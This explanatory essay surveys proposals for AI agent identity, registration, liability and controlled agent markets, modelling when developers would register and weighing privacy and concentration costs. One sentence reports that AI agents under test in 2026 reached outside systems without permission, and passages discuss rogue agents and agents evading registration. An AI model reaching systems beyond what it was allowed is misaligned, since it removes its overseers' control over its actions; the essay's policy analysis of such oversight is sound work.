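The tokens can also help a service deal with an honest agent. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent that can read only text uses the doctor's ordinary login to access a patient portal. The portal gives it a specialist's video, which it can't use, and the doctor overlooks a standard warning that the diagnosis is incomplete. If the agent's credential had shown that it reads only text, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

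### Registration before an agent may transact

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University wants the law to create systems for registering agents, as part of the legal infrastructure that AI requires (*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, 2026). People and companies already depend on similar systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a company must register with a US state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it.

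Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor control, and a user who gives an instruction as vague as "go make $1 million" may not foresee what the agent will do. The other is to give agents legal personhood so that victims could sue them, but the agents would then need assets of their own for a court to seize.

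Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but the law dealt with them through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no such officeholder.

Registration could also make it possible to stop an agent. If the law requires businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, registration "can operate as a form of 'off-switch'", in Hadfield's words as quoted by Percival Labs. A registry could cut the agent off from law-abiding businesses by cancelling its entry, even if nobody could find the computer it runs on.

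*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to be registered through a legal entity called an A-corp and to show their credentials. Businesses would have to check those credentials, much as banks check new customers, and might share liability for any harm if they didn't. Unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate financial services. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

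Werbach proposes in *Agents, Inc* to offer legal protections, including limited liability, in return for registering agents. Courts could set limited liability aside, as they sometimes do for companies. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system to an identified person or organization and having software check the system's legal authority as it acts.

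*AICID* (2026) describes an existing prototype of a small registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. The registry gives each system a permanent identifier and a public profile, which should name the model and the human operator. A journal could ask for the identifier when it receives a paper, but this would work only if researchers admit that an AI system contributed.

### Agent markets with controlled links to the human economy

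*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, proposes markets designed for agents, which it calls sandbox economies. Agents would trade with each other in these markets, and rules would limit how much a crisis there could affect the human economy, or the reverse. The paper calls the degree of connection between the two economies "permeability".

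They want to avoid something like the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading probably worsened a sudden fall in share prices. Hadfield and Koh put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

One way to control the connection between an agent market and the wider economy is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. Under a hypothetical limit of $50 per agent per day, a faulty agent could take out only $50 a day, but someone who controls 10,000 agents could take out $500,000. The market would therefore also need a limit for each person. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human, for some benefits and transactions. One such system scans people's irises.

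Agents would also carry credentials about their record. A marketplace might sign a statement that a selling agent had completed its past orders, which a buyer's agent would accept only if it trusted that marketplace. The authors say that regulators will need powers to punish bad actors and perhaps revoke credentials. Governments could make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

Every service that accepts ordinary money from an agent adds a link between the agent economy and the human economy. Agents that shop on Amazon, for example, are already part of the human economy. No single company or government can therefore control permeability, the degree to which the two economies are connected. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it.

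The proposals place different demands on services and give different parties the power to withdraw a credential:

| Proposal | What a service must do | Who issues the credential | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for instances | Check the ID and restrict agents without one | The company that runs the agent | That company; a service can also block the ID |
| Authenticated delegation | Check the tokens and enforce the user's limits | The identity provider for her identity, the user for the permission | The user |
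| Registration | Refuse to deal with unregistered agents | A registry | The registry |
| Agent markets | Deal with agents that have accepted credentials | Marketplaces and other issuers | Regulators, if the law gives them that power |

### The argument the proposals share

All these proposals rely on much the same argument for reducing harm:

1. Agents need services to do most things that matter.
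2. Services can tell agents from people, and one agent from another.
3. Enough services will demand identification or registration.
4. This demand will screen out harmful agents or deter the people behind them.

Each premise is open to a serious objection, and the replies work better for some kinds of harm than for others.

### Whether agents need the services that check

An agent may be able to get the services it needs from providers that don't require registration. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that agents on Agentverse, a platform where they find and pay each other, can use cryptocurrency as well as card payments. An unregistered agent could also get a registered one to buy things for it. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, and admit that it would be hard to prevent.

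Supporters can reply that a few services, particularly banks and telephone networks, are hard to replace. In an AI Frontiers article that draws on an August 2026 workshop, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu discuss limiting what agents can do in the financial system, to stop rogue agents from acquiring large sums. This reply is strong for fraud, because a fraudster has to collect the money somewhere, but weak for agents that look for weaknesses in software, because such an agent might need only a computer and an open-weight model.

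### Whether services can tell agents apart

An agent that works in a user's browser can look just like the user, and signed web requests identify only agents whose developers choose to sign them. If only agents have to register, a developer can avoid the requirement by making its agent pass for a person. *How to Count AIs* says that human shoppers would face no more checks than they do today, which would spare them inconvenience but leave this loophole open.

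A service could close the loophole by asking every visitor to prove either that they are human or that a verified person is responsible for them. South and colleagues suggest that online spaces meant for people could admit agents if a verified person is responsible for them. But checking every visitor would also require proof from people who have never used an agent. Such checks are easier to justify for a bank transfer, where the customer has already identified herself, than for reading a news site.

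Services may also struggle to distinguish one agent from another. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. Registering the person responsible for an agent avoids part of this problem, because that person answers for every copy, but it does not help a service decide which copy to block.

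### Whether enough services will ask

A shop that requires AI agents to register may lose customers to one that doesn't. Chan and colleagues respond that HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, spread without a central authority enforcing it. Browsers and search engines promoted it, and browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. Agent IDs have no such promoter yet, although a company like Cloudflare could become one by changing its default settings.

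A simple model shows how widely services would have to require registration for developers to gain by registering. Suppose access to all services together is worth *V* to a developer. Services that require registration account for a share *s* of that value, and registering costs *c*, including any liability it brings. A registered developer gets *V* − *c* and an unregistered one gets (1 − *s*)*V*, so a developer gains by registering only if *sV* is greater than *c*.

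If *V* is 100 and *c* is 20, registering pays once *s* exceeds 20%. Now take a developer that expects its agent to cause harm and would have to pay for that harm if registered, so that *c* is 90. It registers only if *s* exceeds 90%:

| Share of value that requires registration | Value kept without registering | Ordinary developer (gets 80 if registered) | Developer expecting liability (gets 10 if registered) |
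|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 30% | 70 | Registers | Stays out |
| 60% | 40 | Registers | Stays out |
| 95% | 5 | Registers | Registers |

When between 20% and 90% of the value of access depends on registration, the developer expecting liability stays out and the other registers. At 60%, the developer that stays out still keeps 40, compared with the 10 it would get by registering. Because the share is measured by value, one bank may matter more than a thousand small websites.

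The result changes if services only slow down unregistered agents, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Suppose such agents keep half the value of the services that ask for registration. The ordinary developer's threshold then doubles to 40%. The developer expecting liability never registers, because it keeps a value of 50 even if every service asks. This approach protects people who have good reasons not to register, but it puts much less pressure on a harmful developer.

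Low registration costs can also be a problem. If using a stolen identity cuts the harmful developer's expected cost of registering from 90 to 30, it registers as soon as the share exceeds 30%. At 60%, it gets 70 by registering instead of 40, and services treat it as trustworthy.

Werbach's limited liability would have a more mixed effect. If it reduced the harmful developer's cost to 50, that developer would register at 60% and become traceable, but it would also face less liability for causing harm.

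### Whether registration prevents harm

A registered agent can still do harm. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Signatures on phone calls have the same limit, since many robocalls carry the highest level of attestation.

Certification can even attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy sites have more to gain from a certificate, so a careless certifier may end up certifying many of them.

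Supporters of registration can answer that it works mainly by deterrence. A developer that expects victims to find it has a reason to be careful, even if nobody inspected its agent in advance. But a developer has much less to fear if it has no assets to pay damages with, or is in a country that will not cooperate with the courts. Registries could require insurance, but that would raise the cost for everyone else.

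In 2026 AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission, so conditions on willing entrants do not replace security.

### Concentration, anonymity and small developers

Whoever issues credentials or keeps the register gains power over developers, as Google does by certifying assistants on Android. Dey and Viradecha compare the closed systems of Amazon, Microsoft and Google with Agentverse, an open one. The three companies offer well-developed tools for running and identifying agents, but each uses its own identity system. Agentverse lets developers register agents without a large company's approval, and its public register listed over 36,000 in early 2026. But it has few built-in controls on what agents do, and an entry there does not provide the legal accountability that Hadfield wants. Dey and Viradecha say there is still no settled way for an agent from Agentverse to prove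 its identity and reputation on Amazon's platform.

A common standard would let developers move between platforms, but it could make tracking easier. South and colleagues warn that identity providers could see which services a person's agents use and build a profile of that person. They suggest giving an agent a different pseudonym at each service, or using credentials that reveal only the fact a service needs, such as whether the user is an adult. Tools for renewing and withdrawing those credentials are less mature.

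An agent's ID can expose its user even if it contains no name. Chan and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal who the user is, and that a government could force the company that runs the agent to identify them. Companies could also track an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies. Whistleblowers and journalists' sources might therefore avoid using agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold people's identities and release them only under certain conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, but the intermediary would be an attractive target for hackers.

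Registration may be too expensive for small developers. In the model, registering costs 20, so a developer whose access is worth only 15 will never register. If 60% of that value requires registration, the developer keeps 6, and if all of it does, the developer keeps nothing. A fee based on revenue would help, but the developer would still face paperwork and liability.

Another problem with Chan and colleagues' IDs is that people who run their own agents have no company to issue one. They suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of certificates for secure websites. This would make IDs easy to get, but an ID issued automatically would do little to establish who is responsible for the agent.

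Records of past behaviour could also favour established agents. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite research suggesting that erasing old records can keep customers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. Erasure would give newcomers a better chance, but it would also help an agent with a bad record start again.

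### Official work

Governments have so far done more on standards than on registration. The NIST project on agent identity described earlier deals with agents inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that the project's concept paper identified five areas of work but gave no guidance on how to build a system. They also list the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, began in February 2026. They found no US federal law on AI identity, and no country with a framework for deciding who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm.

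In October 2025, Singapore published security guidance that covered identity spoofing, and in January 2026 it published a governance framework for AI agents. The EU is introducing digital identity wallets designed for citizens. A wallet could help a user prove who she is before she delegates a task to an agent, but it would not by itself identify the agent. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is.

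In a comment on AI Frontiers, a reader of the article by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu objected that EU law already provides some accountability without a register. The reader wrote that under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's legal duties. The reader acknowledged that this rule covers only high-risk systems and does not help agents identify each other. It would probably not cover an agent that books train tickets.
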